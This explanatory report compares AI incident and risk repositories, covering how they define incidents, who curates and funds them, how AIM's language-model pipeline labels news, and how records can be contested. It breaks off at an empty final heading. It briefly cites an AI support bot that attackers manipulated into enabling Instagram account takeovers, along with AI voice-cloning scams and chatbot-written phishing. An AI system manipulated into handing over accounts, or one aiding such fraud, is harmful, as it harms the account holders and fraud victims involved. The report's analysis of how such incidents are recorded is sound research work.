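# AI incident and risk repositories: who decides what they contain, how their categories change, and what their data can support

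## The repositories and the words they use

AI incident and risk repositories are public collections that document how artificial intelligence systems cause harm, come close to causing it, or might cause it in future. The five best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the MIT AI Risk Repository. Researchers count their entries to look for trends, companies use them in risk assessments, and policymakers cite them as evidence. The repositories have similar names and overlapping subjects, but an entry in one may not be the same kind of thing as an entry in another.

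An AI support bot at Meta reportedly enabled takeovers of high-profile Instagram accounts. AIID's editors dated the event to 31 May 2026 and numbered it Incident 1510. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), by the database's lead editor, lists it as one of 148 new records for May to July.

In AIID, the case is a public allegation that a specific harm happened and that an AI system played a part in it. The editors do not rule on whether the allegation is true. In AIM, the case could appear as a cluster of news articles that a language model had classified under "incident". An AVID record would leave out the account holders and describe the weakness, which is that a support chatbot with power over accounts can be manipulated. That record would be valid even if nobody had lost an account. The nearest entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository would be a line from a published framework warning that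 attackers can exploit AI systems, possibly written before the bot existed.

### What one entry stands for

AIID, AIM and AIAAIC collect events, while AVID collects weaknesses. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes AVID as an open-source catalogue of how AI models, datasets and systems fail, with a taxonomy that covers security, ethics and performance. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects descriptions of risks, and holds more than 1,600 from more than 65 frameworks and papers, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page. That total can rise when people publish more frameworks, even if AI systems do no more damage.

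Counting events and weaknesses together distorts any statistic about harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records about AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools with some independence. It includes both events and weaknesses, and labels each record by kind. Of the 202 records of real-world attacks and of failures without an attacker, 179 involved actual harm, compared with 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. The overall share, 38%, therefore depends mostly on how many records of each kind the curators collected.

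| Repository | Launch | Steward | One entry is | Source material | Who or what admits entries | Latest dated size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | November 2020 | Responsible AI Collaborative | An event of alleged harm or near harm | Mostly news articles; also court filings, academic articles, social media posts | Human editors, from open submissions | 1,460 incidents (spring 2026); numbering at 1828 (mid-November 2026) |
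| AIM | 2023 | OECD | An incident or hazard, built from a cluster of articles | News, through the Event Registry platform | Language models | About 19,533 incidents and hazards (2 December 2026) |
| AIAAIC | 2019 | AIAAIC, an independent initiative | An incident or controversy | Public sources and open submissions | Human reviewers | 905 incidents (5 May 2024) |
| AVID | 2022 | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | A weakness in a model, dataset or system | Evaluations and reports of failures | Its maintainers | No dated total |
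| MIT AI Risk Repository | 2024 | MIT FutureTech, with the University of Queensland | A risk described in a document | Published frameworks and papers | Researchers | More than 1,600 risks (2026) |

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in AIID, and 9,218 incidents plus 5,312 hazards in AIM, as of spring 2026. By 2 December, the front page of OECD's *AIM* showed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, without separating the two. That is some 5,000 more than in spring, or roughly 20 to 25 a day. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives two daily averages on the same page, around 10 and around 30, and the growth fits the higher one better.

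The front page of the AI Incident Database (AIID) had reached Incident 1828 by mid-November 2026. Record numbers run higher than the true count because editors retire some of them when they merge duplicates, but the gap is small, as the numbering stood near 1470 around the time of the spring count. A November total close to 1,800 is a fair guess. The same method would greatly overestimate the total for AIAAIC, where Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents in May 2024 although the numbering had already passed 1,400.

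In spring, AIM held about six times as many incidents as AIID. Some of the gap comes from differences in method. Mengesha and colleagues found that AIM had many more duplicates than AIID, and more composite stories that describe a pattern rather than a specific event.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker is often listed beside these five, but it takes its reports from AIID. Its developers use language models to classify them along five taxonomies, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The tracker therefore lacks any incident that AIID's contributors missed, and finding the same trend in both does not provide independent confirmation. The tracker is also easy to confuse with the MIT AI Risk Repository, because it is on the repository's website, but the repository collects risks that people have written about, not events.

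### Three definitions of an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that there was no consensus as of July 2025 on what an AI incident is. Most uses of the term share the idea of an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, and the three event repositories build on that idea differently. The AIID column below follows *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), and the AIAAIC column follows the wording that Agarwal and Nene quote.

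| | AIID | OECD (for AIM) | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The happening | An "alleged harm or near harm event" | An "event, circumstance or series of events" | A sudden event, or "trigger", that becomes public |
| The consequence | Harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | A "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" |
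| The part AI plays | An AI system is "implicated" | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to the harm, directly or indirectly | The event arises in the context of AI |
| A near miss | Counts | Does not count; it is a hazard | The wording leaves it open |

AIID's definition of an incident explicitly includes alleged harm. The OECD's definition requires that harm happened, but the two differ less in practice. On 1 December 2026, the OECD's AIM listed as an incident a lawsuit in which parents allege that Google's Gemini harmed pupils' education, and the machine-written explanation beside it includes the phrase "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)". AIAAIC's definition does not mention harm, and it is the only one of the three that requires an incident to be public. The other two repositories also depend on publicity, since their curators can only use what somebody has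 published.

These differences affect which events count as AI incidents. Agarwal and Nene concluded that the answer depends on the definition for two AIAAIC entries from 2024, one about Adobe training its Firefly image model on competitors' images and one about OpenAI scraping YouTube to train GPT-4. They used a shorter OECD wording that covers harm to persons, property and the environment, and infringements of human rights. The current wording explicitly names intellectual property rights, which gives both entries a better claim to be incidents.

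The definitions also differ in what they count as AI. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Atherton and McGregor base their definition on capabilities that people associate with human intelligence, and their "system" can include the operators and workflows around a model. AIAAIC also covers algorithms and automation generally, so it could include a harmful program that makes no inferences.

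### Near harm, hazards and issues

In AIID, a near harm is an event that could readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near harm, but a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down usually isn't, because a built-in safeguard stopped it. Atherton and McGregor apply the same test to a voice-cloning scam, which can enter the database as an incident if a bank employee steps in just before the victim transfers the money.

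The OECD's "hazard" and AIID's "issue" both refer to potential harm without a qualifying event, but their definitions differ. An OECD hazard is an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident. An AIID issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The bank case would therefore be an incident in AIID but a hazard under the OECD definition, because no money moved. A researcher who excludes AIM's hazards to compare it with AIID would remove near harms from AIM while keeping them in AIID.

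Two years after AIID launched, a backlog of submissions that didn't meet the incident criteria had built up in its review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed indexing them as a second tier, called issues. It also introduced the term "variant" for cases where a system keeps producing much the same harm from much the same causes.

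AIM uses the hazard label broadly. On 1 December 2026 it covered a warning from Denmark's central bank about AI-driven cyber risk and an announcement by Nvidia and SpaceX of an orbital data centre that had not launched or hurt anyone. AIID's guide presumes that forecasts and speculative scenarios are not incidents, and an ordinary product announcement would be unlikely to qualify even as an issue.

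### The vocabulary of curation

In AIID, a report is a source document, usually a news article, that editors attach to an incident record. The term can mislead readers from aviation or medicine, where an incident report tends to be a first-hand account from someone involved. By spring 2026, contributors had made 5,866 submissions to AIID for its 1,460 incidents, or about four per incident. A count of reports is therefore a better measure of press attention than of events.

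Curation is all the work that turns sources into records: admitting them, deciding what each one covers, and describing, labelling, merging and removing them. An inclusion rule is the stated test a candidate must pass to be admitted. Records are usually then sorted with a taxonomy, which is a defined set of categories such as types of harm or cause. Annotation means assigning those categories, whether a person or a language model does it.

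Annotators have considerable discretion in choosing categories. Atherton filed the Instagram case under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse, but the same list has headings for impersonation and fraud and for privacy and identity, and either would have been defensible. Researchers measure consistency with inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent annotators give the same record the same category. They often correct it for chance, because annotators can agree often even when they label at random. If two annotators each randomly label 90% of records "misuse" and 10% "failure", they will agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

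Category drift is a change over time in what a category covers in practice, whether or not its name or definition changes. In the October 2026 edition of AIID's guide, Atherton and McGregor expanded the standard vocabulary for AI agents and coding assistants without requiring editors to retag every older record. This could cause drift, because editors may now use the newer classes for cases they would once have tagged as chatbots. "Chatbots" would then cover less than before under the same name, and agent cases would appear to surge.

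A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. Kumar and colleagues made one between their registry and a list of ten security risks for AI agents from OWASP, a software security organisation. They marked 36 of their 487 records as outside the list's scope.

### The models, and the missing official record

The founders of the AI Incident Database (AIID) took their idea from transport and computer security. In the database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*, they credit much of the improvement in air safety to the industry's shared archive of accidents and incidents, and note that fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The counterpart in security is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a permanent identifier so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. A separate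 scheme, the Common Weakness Enumeration, classifies types of flaw. Because the two are separate, curators can revise a classification without renumbering the records. Kumar and colleagues copied this separation for their registry.

When AIID borrowed from aviation, it broadened the meaning of "incident" to include accidents. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident is a case in which the risk of an accident rises sharply, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew puts out. An aviation incident is therefore close to what AIID calls near harm.

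AI repositories also lack two kinds of information that aviation figures rely on. The first is evidence from inside the event, such as the flight logs and expert investigations used in the US Federal Aviation Administration's database. AIID and AIM depend mainly on the press. The second is exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, which might be measured in users, conversations, automated decisions or miles driven. In aviation, passenger miles make it possible to calculate a fatality rate from a list of crashes. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody publishes the equivalent for most kinds of AI harm, and without it a more dangerous system looks the same as a more widely used one. Even in aviation, Kumar and colleagues note, NASA's voluntary reporting system warns its users against estimating total frequency from its reports.

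No authority holds a complete record against which to check the public ones either. The EU and California require some developers to report some serious incidents, and New York will from 2027, but Mengesha and colleagues found no duty to publish those reports in any of the three. In slides for a 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) still listed a mandatory, federally overseen repository among its ideas for improving current practice. Analysts can compare AIID with AIM and AIAAIC, but the three draw on much of the same public material, and all of them will miss an event that never became public.

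## Who runs each repository and who can contest a decision

No court or regulator oversees any of the five repositories. Each steward decides what to include and how to label it, and anyone who objects to a record generally has to persuade the steward that made it. AIID publishes more than the others about its people, rules and funding, so most of what outsiders can check is about AIID.

### AIID's organisation and money

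Work on the AI Incident Database began in late 2018, according to McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and civil society groups, helped build the database. McGregor and others later founded the Responsible AI Collaborative to run it.

The Collaborative is small. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists three voting board members: Patrick Hall of George Washington University, Heather Frase of the company Veraitech and Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University. McGregor is executive director. Only Atherton and McGregor are incident editors, who resolve submissions and maintain the records. Several of the engineers work for the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, which became a partner in February 2024 according to the AI Incident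 Database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024). The staff list also names McGregor as a director of that institute, so the head of the database has also worked for one of its main supporters.

Philanthropy paid for some of the earlier work, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 grant for maintaining the database. An older staff page, AI Incident Database's *Why "AI Incidents"?*, lists a grant investigator at Longview Philanthropy as a board observer. The Collaborative's own tax filing is of little use for estimating its total funding. The profile in Granted AI's *Responsible Ai Collaborative* lists $1 in assets and $1 in annual income, presumably because the Collaborative reports its expenses through the Players Philanthropy Fund, a charity that handles money on its behalf.

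In 2026 the Collaborative sought funding from companies. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) explained that hosting costs had jumped in December 2025, a month after users transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times. McGregor doubted that philanthropy was suited to paying for routine maintenance and proposed a one-year trial of sponsorship by firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services. Sponsors would get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database".

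The lead sponsor is Trustible, which sells AI governance software and will show AIID reports inside its product. Trustible (2026) promised to have no role in editorial decisions, including which incidents enter the database and how editors evaluate them. This promise is compatible with the offer of "direct input" if "development" means software and new features, but neither text makes that distinction. A sponsor could still influence which tools or specialised databases the Collaborative builds without changing any records.

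Sponsors of this kind also benefit when AI incidents look numerous and serious. In Trustible's announcement, McGregor described the link between incidents and the company's recommendations as an answer to "why spend money on AI governance?" Nothing suggests that a sponsor has altered a record, and outsiders can hold Trustible to the promise.

Some people connected with the database have had ties to companies that appear in it. Neama Dadkhahnikoo, a former executive director, was a product manager at Google while in that role. Helen Toner, now a non-voting emeritus member of AIID's board, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, though the staff page still lists her as an OpenAI board member. Hall has links to AI risk consultancies. AIID discloses these affiliations, but its editorial guide has no rule on when an editor must step aside from a case.

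### A few people supply most of the material

Mengesha and colleagues report that AIID had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most of the submissions came from one person, Atherton, who has 3,336 reports on the AIID leaderboard, or 57% of the total. Khoa Lam, a former data editor, is second among named contributors with 417. The other 121 named contributors submitted 1,179 reports, or about ten each on average. The leaderboard and the figures from Mengesha and colleagues probably date from about the same time, since both include 934 anonymous submissions.

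Atherton is also credited with 902 new incidents, roughly six in ten of the 1,460 then in the database. Another 1,011 of his contributions added reports to existing incidents, which improves those records without enlarging the database. Some of this is ordinary editorial work, but he finds most of the cases and is also one of the two people who decide whether cases qualify. If he had less time, the number of new incidents recorded could fall sharply even if just as many were happening.

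Open submission therefore provides only a weak check on the editors. Atherton and McGregor's "two-pass" workflow is a single edit in two stages, entering the source and then building the incident record. Under the guide, editors should seek review when they are unsure which record a report belongs to, but the guide does not require a second person to approve ordinary cases.

### What a submitter controls and what an editor controls

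A submitter chooses the source and enters its address, title, authors, dates and full text. The submitter also suggests whether to classify it as an incident or an issue, which existing record, if any, it belongs to, and when the event happened. Editors can reject any of these suggestions and attach the source to another incident, treat it as an issue or leave it out.

Editors write the title and a description of about 500 characters. They also decide what goes in the fields that matter most to the parties: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, those harmed and the systems involved. They have much less freedom with the source article. Atherton and McGregor treat copying an article into the database as preservation, so editors may remove advertisements and menus but must not paraphrase the text without saying so. A reader who distrusts an editor's summary can compare it with the copied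 article.

The Japanese version of the AI Incident Database's terms of use (*利用規約*), which took effect in August 2025, requires submitters to vouch for the accuracy of what they post. They must also agree to cover claims that arise from it, even though the Collaborative may edit or delete the material without notice.

### Correcting an AIID record

Suppose a company is listed as the alleged deployer in an incident but believes its product contained no AI. Under the guide, editors should revise a record when later reporting undermines its central claim, and they may reclassify or remove it if nothing still indicates that AI was involved. They should correct errors openly and leave a note if they change the boundary of the incident. These instructions are for editors, and they don't give the company a form to fill in, a deadline for a reply or an independent person to hear an appeal.

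The company can write to the general address on the AI Incident Database's *Contact and Follow* page, which has no separate route for complaints about records. The database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a public list of reports flagged because they may have problems, but a flag does not commit anyone to making a decision.

AIID's terms of use set out one formal procedure, which covers copyright. A newspaper can demand that AIID remove the text of an article, and the person who posted it can file a counter-notice to have it restored. The procedure doesn't help a company that objects to the label "alleged deployer", because the company is disputing the accuracy of the record, not the ownership of the text.

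The company's best option may be to publish its evidence and submit it as a new report. Anyone can do this, but it is much easier for a corporation with a press office than for a private person. The guide protects private victims in a different way, by telling editors to leave out a harmed person's name when it adds nothing to the account.

AIID will rarely remove a record just because someone denies the allegation, since it collects allegations and does not rule on them. If a case is settled without an admission, editors are still supposed to describe the wrongdoing as alleged. If an editor mistakenly merges a parent company's name with a subsidiary's, all of the subsidiary's incidents move to the parent's page, and the ordinary editing tools cannot reverse the change. The guide warns editors to stop work after a bad merge because repairing it may require recovering data from the database.

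### The rules for AIID's taxonomies

Control over categories is separate from control over individual records. The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts several taxonomies side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (30 May 2025) sets out seven principles for accepting new taxonomies, covering relevance, scientific rigour, practical use, neutrality, maintenance, licensing and technical compatibility.

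Under the policy's principle on rigour, the people or organisations classifying incidents should have established expertise in AI safety, ethics, incidents, reliability or risk. The policy also strongly prefers taxonomies with peer review or academic validation. It does not name the people who judge whether a proposal meets these standards, but it invites those with an ongoing commitment to classifying incidents to enquire about joining the decision process.

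Insiders helped write two of the taxonomies that AIID hosted before the policy. Frase co-wrote the harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and McGregor co-wrote one called Goals, Methods, and Failures. Both have relevant expertise. One ground for refusing a new taxonomy is that it largely duplicates an existing one, but the policy has no rule about whether people who helped write an existing taxonomy may judge a competing proposal.

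Under its maintenance principle, AIID would "prefer" organisations that intend to clarify their categories and keep applying them to new incidents, and taxonomies that already cover the applicable records, but does not require either. Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the hosted taxonomies covers the full database. The policy has no procedure for retiring a taxonomy that its contributors abandon. The licensing principle partly makes up for this by requiring contributors to place their work under AIID's Creative Commons licence, which allows others to continue it.

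The neutrality principle is the hardest to apply. It rules out political bias and the promotion of particular products, and it requires categories that describe incidents "objectively without blaming implicated parties". A taxonomy with the headings "developer at fault", "deployer at fault" and "user at fault" would fail this test, even for cases in which a court had found the deployer at fault. The editorial guide allows an incident's title to state such a finding directly, so editors could record a proven violation there, but researchers could not count such violations by category.

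The causal taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which AIID hosts, is a closer case. It sorts incidents by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional and whether it arose before or after deployment. For the takeovers of Instagram accounts, "human" and "intentional" would point to the attackers, while "AI" and "unintentional" would point to Meta's support bot, and indirectly to Meta for giving it power over accounts. Both descriptions are defensible and neither expressly blames anyone, but they direct attention to different parties.

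Hosting this taxonomy is consistent with AIID's neutrality principle only if the principle bars judgments about fault but allows statements about cause. That reading is sensible, but the policy does not make it explicit. Without that distinction, a company could object to almost any useful causal category as a breach of neutrality, and AIID could reject an unwelcome taxonomy for the same reason.

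### The other four stewards

The OECD runs AIM as part of its work on a common international framework for reporting incidents. When it launched the test version, the OECD described an expert group from government, universities, the technical community and initiatives such as the Responsible AI Collaborative. The experts worked on shared terms and did not review individual entries. Software reviews the entries, using a platform that scans 150,000 news sources. Neither the launch announcement nor the overview on the OECD's *AI Incidents* page names a funder, though some accounts say the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy, has supported AIM.

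AIM gives reasons for its labels. The OECD page for one record, about Meta's legal action over deepfake advertisements, includes a machine-written explanation that the case is an incident because the harm had already occurred. Someone who disagrees can see which premise to dispute, but the two OECD pages describe no procedure for contesting the label, and no named editor is responsible for the decision.

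Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC. A working group of more than 25 volunteers developed its taxonomy, a process that Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. The group met at least every two weeks from June 2023 and decided by rough consensus, a practice from internet engineering in which a group must address objections but need not satisfy every objector. Members labelled the same cases separately, compared results and rewrote definitions where they disagreed. Their employers included Volkswagen and India's Department of Telecommunications, and the stated safeguard is that everyone took part in a personal capacity. The process let outsiders help shape the categories but gave them no way to appeal against an individual entry.

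AVID belongs to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit. AVID keeps its records in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where outsiders can raise objections publicly. Its maintainers decide what to do about each objection.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is based at MIT FutureTech, a joint project of the university's Initiative on the Digital Economy and its computer science and AI laboratory. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's page lists a core team of eight, some of them also at the University of Queensland. Neil Thompson is the supervising investigator and Alexander Saeri is the project director. The page lists no funder and no appeal procedure, so an author who thinks the team has misread a framework would have to contact the researchers.

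The repositories also share people. McGregor advises the MIT initiative and belongs to the OECD's network of experts, as does Frase. McGregor and two members of the MIT team also co-wrote the spring 2026 comparison of AIID and AIM with Mengesha and colleagues, so a leader of one database helped assess its rival. The paper discloses its authors' affiliations. Mengesha and colleagues inferred, without counting duplicates in either database, that AIM probably splits some incidents across several entries, because it groups articles within a rolling four-day window and may treat later coverage as a new event. They also noted, as a weakness of AIID, that some of its records cover a cluster of incidents under one title.

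### How the CVE programme handles the same problems

The CVE list of software flaws is a more formal system. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs it with money from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Several hundred organisations, including software companies, open-source projects and national response teams, may assign CVE identifiers, each within a defined scope. A researcher who finds a flaw normally goes first to the organisation responsible for that product, and an authority of last resort handles products that no one else covers.

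This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because a software company may decide whether a weakness in its own product deserves an identifier. The programme addresses this through appeals. A researcher or company that disagrees with a decision first contacts the organisation that made it, and can then appeal to the body that oversees that organisation and, if necessary, to the level above. During the dispute, the record can carry a "disputed" tag. If the programme rejects an entry, its identifier stays on the list, marked as rejected, so readers can distinguish it from one that never existed.

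| | Who decides on entries | Route for an outsider who objects | How the record shows a dispute or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Several hundred authorised organisations | Appeal in stages to higher bodies | "Disputed" tag; rejected numbers stay listed |
| AIID | Two named editors | General email address or a new submission; no appeal procedure | Cautious wording and optional notes; merged numbers redirect |
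| AIM | Language models | None described | None described |
| AIAAIC | Human reviewers | Unclear | Unclear |
| AVID | Its maintainers | Public objection on GitHub; appeal unclear | Unclear |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Research team | Contact with the team; no appeal described | None described |

AIID could easily adopt the "disputed" tag and the permanent list of rejected numbers, but sharing the power to create records would be harder. CVE relies on companies to document their own flaws, and McGregor argues that AI companies avoid documenting harm because plaintiffs could obtain the records in a lawsuit. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a federation of incident databases, but concedes that after eight years this has not happened as intended. McGregor thinks governments should start with AI security incidents, where companies already accept reporting flaws.

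CVE had elaborate rules but still depended on one government for its funding. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run the programme would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment, and members of the programme's board announced a new foundation to reduce this dependence.

AIID has no guaranteed source of money to replace its sponsors if the trial fails. If AIID closed, another organisation could take over its records, because the Collaborative publishes downloadable copies of the database and its licence lets others reuse the incident records, classifications and lists of companies and people. The licence does not cover the text of the news articles, so the new organisation would need fresh permission for that text. The MIT team also publishes most of its work under an open licence.

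## Deciding whether an event is admitted

AIID, AIM and AIAAIC all select events from published material. AIID's two editors assess each submission against a written set of questions. AIM's language models apply the OECD's definitions to about 1,000 news events a day. AIAAIC's reviewers use the broadest rule, which covers harm and public controversies involving either AI or ordinary automation.

### AIID's five questions

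Version 2 of AIID's guide (Atherton and McGregor, 1 October 2026) contains a five-question test. A submission becomes an incident if the answer to all five questions is yes.

1. **Is there a specific event?** Editors need a single occurrence or a series they can trace. A general risk, a trend or a criticism of a product is not enough.
2. **Is an AI system identifiable?** The source must establish that AI played a part, but nobody needs to know which model it was.
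3. **Did the AI system help to cause the harm?** It is not enough that an AI company employed someone in the story, or that somebody planned to use the data for AI.
4. **Is there harm or credible near harm?** Editors must be able to name who or what suffered, and the effect must be worse than an everyday annoyance.
5. **Is the evidence adequate?** Editors need one or more sources that back up the essentials, and they must be able to express any doubts without turning the record into speculation.

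Fairly minor harm can be enough for an event to be admitted, such as a court filing that a lawyer had to correct, an unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation. However, editors may not treat scale as a substitute for harm. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is down show that the fault was widespread, but not that it hurt anyone.

For several common types of case, admission depends on whether the AI's output had any effect outside a laboratory or a draft. An invented legal citation becomes an incident when a lawyer files it in court. A deepfake becomes one when someone circulates it and it causes harm. A scam can qualify once the scammer uses the fake material on a target, even if the target sends no money.

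The guide also lists material that editors should presume is not an incident:

- forecasts and thought experiments
- general criticism of a technology
- model errors that stay inside testing or private drafting
- security demonstrations that nobody has exploited
- routine downtime
- stories in which AI is only a label, a funding goal or the destination for some data
- aggregate claims that editors cannot break down into events

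A source can overcome any of these presumptions by documenting a concrete event that passes the tests for cause and harm, such as an outage that interrupted emergency care.

Some older records in the AI Incident Database might not meet its current criteria, so researchers cannot assume that every record does. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses Incident 348, in which YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed election-fraud content disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. The paper describes this as a possible harm to society but says it is unclear whether any individual viewer was directly harmed. Version 2 assigns studies that report a pattern without identifying specific events to the issues collection, so an editor applying it strictly might not admit Incident 348 now. The database's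 page on its criteria calls them "adaptive" and describes editors as working from a growing set of rules.

### The but-for test

Editors answer the third question by imagining the event without the AI system. If the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way, the system is not implicated. A system can be implicated even if it was not the only or main cause and its developer did nothing wrong.

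The test works well when AI is only in the background. Suppose a company collects its employees' messages to train a model and leaves the files open to anyone on its network. The files would be just as exposed without the model, so the leak fails the test. The Instagram takeovers pass it because, without a support bot that had control over accounts, the attackers would have needed another way in.

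Deliberate misuse is harder to judge. A fraudster who clones a voice might have stolen the same money by impersonating the person without AI. The words "in substantially the same way" are a reason to admit the case, because an ordinary impersonation would have been a different method. But the same reasoning could justify admitting almost any crime in which someone used AI. A phishing email written by a chatbot may differ from a human one only in its grammar, and editors have to decide whether that difference is substantial.

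The test can also exclude too much. Suppose a benefits agency's algorithm wrongly flags a family for fraud, but the agency's caseworkers would have flagged the family anyway. A strict reading excludes the case because the harm would have happened without the algorithm, even though the algorithm made the decision. Lawyers call this problem overdetermination. AIID's editors can still admit such a case, because Atherton and McGregor describe the but-for question as "usually sufficient" and the underlying requirement as an important role in the chain of events.

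Paeth and colleagues point out that even a full investigation may not answer the question, because it is about something that did not happen.

### When a safeguard prevents the harm

Under AIID's rules, an event usually doesn't count as a near harm if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Without this rule, every dangerous request that a chatbot refused could enter the database as a near harm.

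The rule is hard to apply when the safeguard is a person, because AIID's "system" can include its human operators. If a test driver brakes because an automated car has failed to stop, the driver resembles the factory worker who cuts power to a dangerous robot, a case the guide treats as near harm. But the driver is also an operator whose job is to catch such failures, so the braking could instead be interpreted as a safeguard working inside the system. The guide does not settle this, and a company could use the second interpretation to argue that no error caught by its human reviewers should ever count.

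Atherton and McGregor allow an attempted cyberattack to count as near harm if it put a real target in credible danger and failed because of outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance. They warn editors not to count every blocked probe.

### AIM's pipeline

AIM publishes cases without an editor reading each one first. The OECD's methodology page describes an automatic process that replaced older machine-learning methods in November 2024.

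1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day. It groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags the event with concepts. AIM retrieves events with AI-related tags, which include artificial intelligence, machine learning, generative AI, self-driving car and facial recognition.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, filters out events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. It works from Event Registry's summary of the event.
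3. GPT-4o, a larger model, classifies the remaining events as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
4. The models repeat this process on the text of the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. If GPT-4o first labels an event an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, it becomes a hazard. If no article comes out as either, AIM drops the event.
5. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and details such as type of harm and severity. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by the outlets' ranking in their own countries. It also checks whether the event belongs with an existing entry.

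The vote in the fourth step helps most when the articles are independent. If the models misread one article in five at random, a majority vote over three articles would cut the error rate to about one in ten (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104). If all three articles reprint the same agency story, models that misread one will probably misread the others in the same way, and the error rate will stay near one in five. The vote also can't correct a consistent error about what counts as harm, because the same models assess every article.

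The page's description of the system may be out of date. It names only models from 2024 and early 2025. It lists three possible labels, but the machine-written explanations on entries from November and December 2026 also mention "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". The models' instructions therefore contain categories that the page does not explain, and outsiders cannot tell when the OECD added them.

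### Ten entries a day or thirty

The OECD's methodology page gives two daily averages, 10 and 30, and the higher one is right for incidents and hazards together. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,273 entries when its newest were dated 21 November 2026, and about 19,660 when its newest were dated 5 December, an increase of about 28 a day. Some of the growth may come from older events, because the OECD has been reclassifying its material from before November 2024 with the new method.

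The lower figure may be out of date, or it may describe only incidents. The models had labelled 17 of the 37 entries at the top of the list on those two dates as incidents and the other 20 as hazards. At that ratio, 28 entries a day would include about 13 incidents. The news site AI News, reporting on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, gives a six-month average of 326 AIM incidents a month as of January 2026, or about 11 a day. The figure of 30 a day is therefore unsuitable as a rate of incidents.

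### AIAAIC's wider rule

AIAAIC invites the public to report any incident or controversy "driven by or relating to AI, algorithms or automation" through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. It asks for the actual or potential impact and for links to trusted sources. It is particularly interested in cases of demonstrable harm and cases where a system's real or perceived secrecy contributed to a backlash.

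This rule has no but-for test, so an event can qualify because it relates to AI, even if AI did not cause it. On the repository's front sheet, however, AIAAIC describes its entries as "driven by and relating to" these technologies. Read literally, "and" would require a causal role, but the form's "or" fits better with a collection that includes controversies.

AIAAIC's emphasis on controversy goes back to its origins. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI. A system can damage a company's reputation without harming anyone, so it made sense to collect controversies.

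In 2024, Abercrombie and colleagues reported that the repository held more than 1,500 incidents and issues, while Agarwal and Nene counted 905 incidents in May of that year. If both figures are right, about two in five entries were issues.

AIAAIC also covers plain automation, so it could admit a case that the other two might miss, such as a payroll program that follows fixed instructions and underpays thousands of workers. The drawback of using controversy as a criterion is that it depends on attention, so a damaging product that nobody has heard of could not enter the repository, while a harmless one could if it attracted angry headlines.

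### Five cases under the three rules

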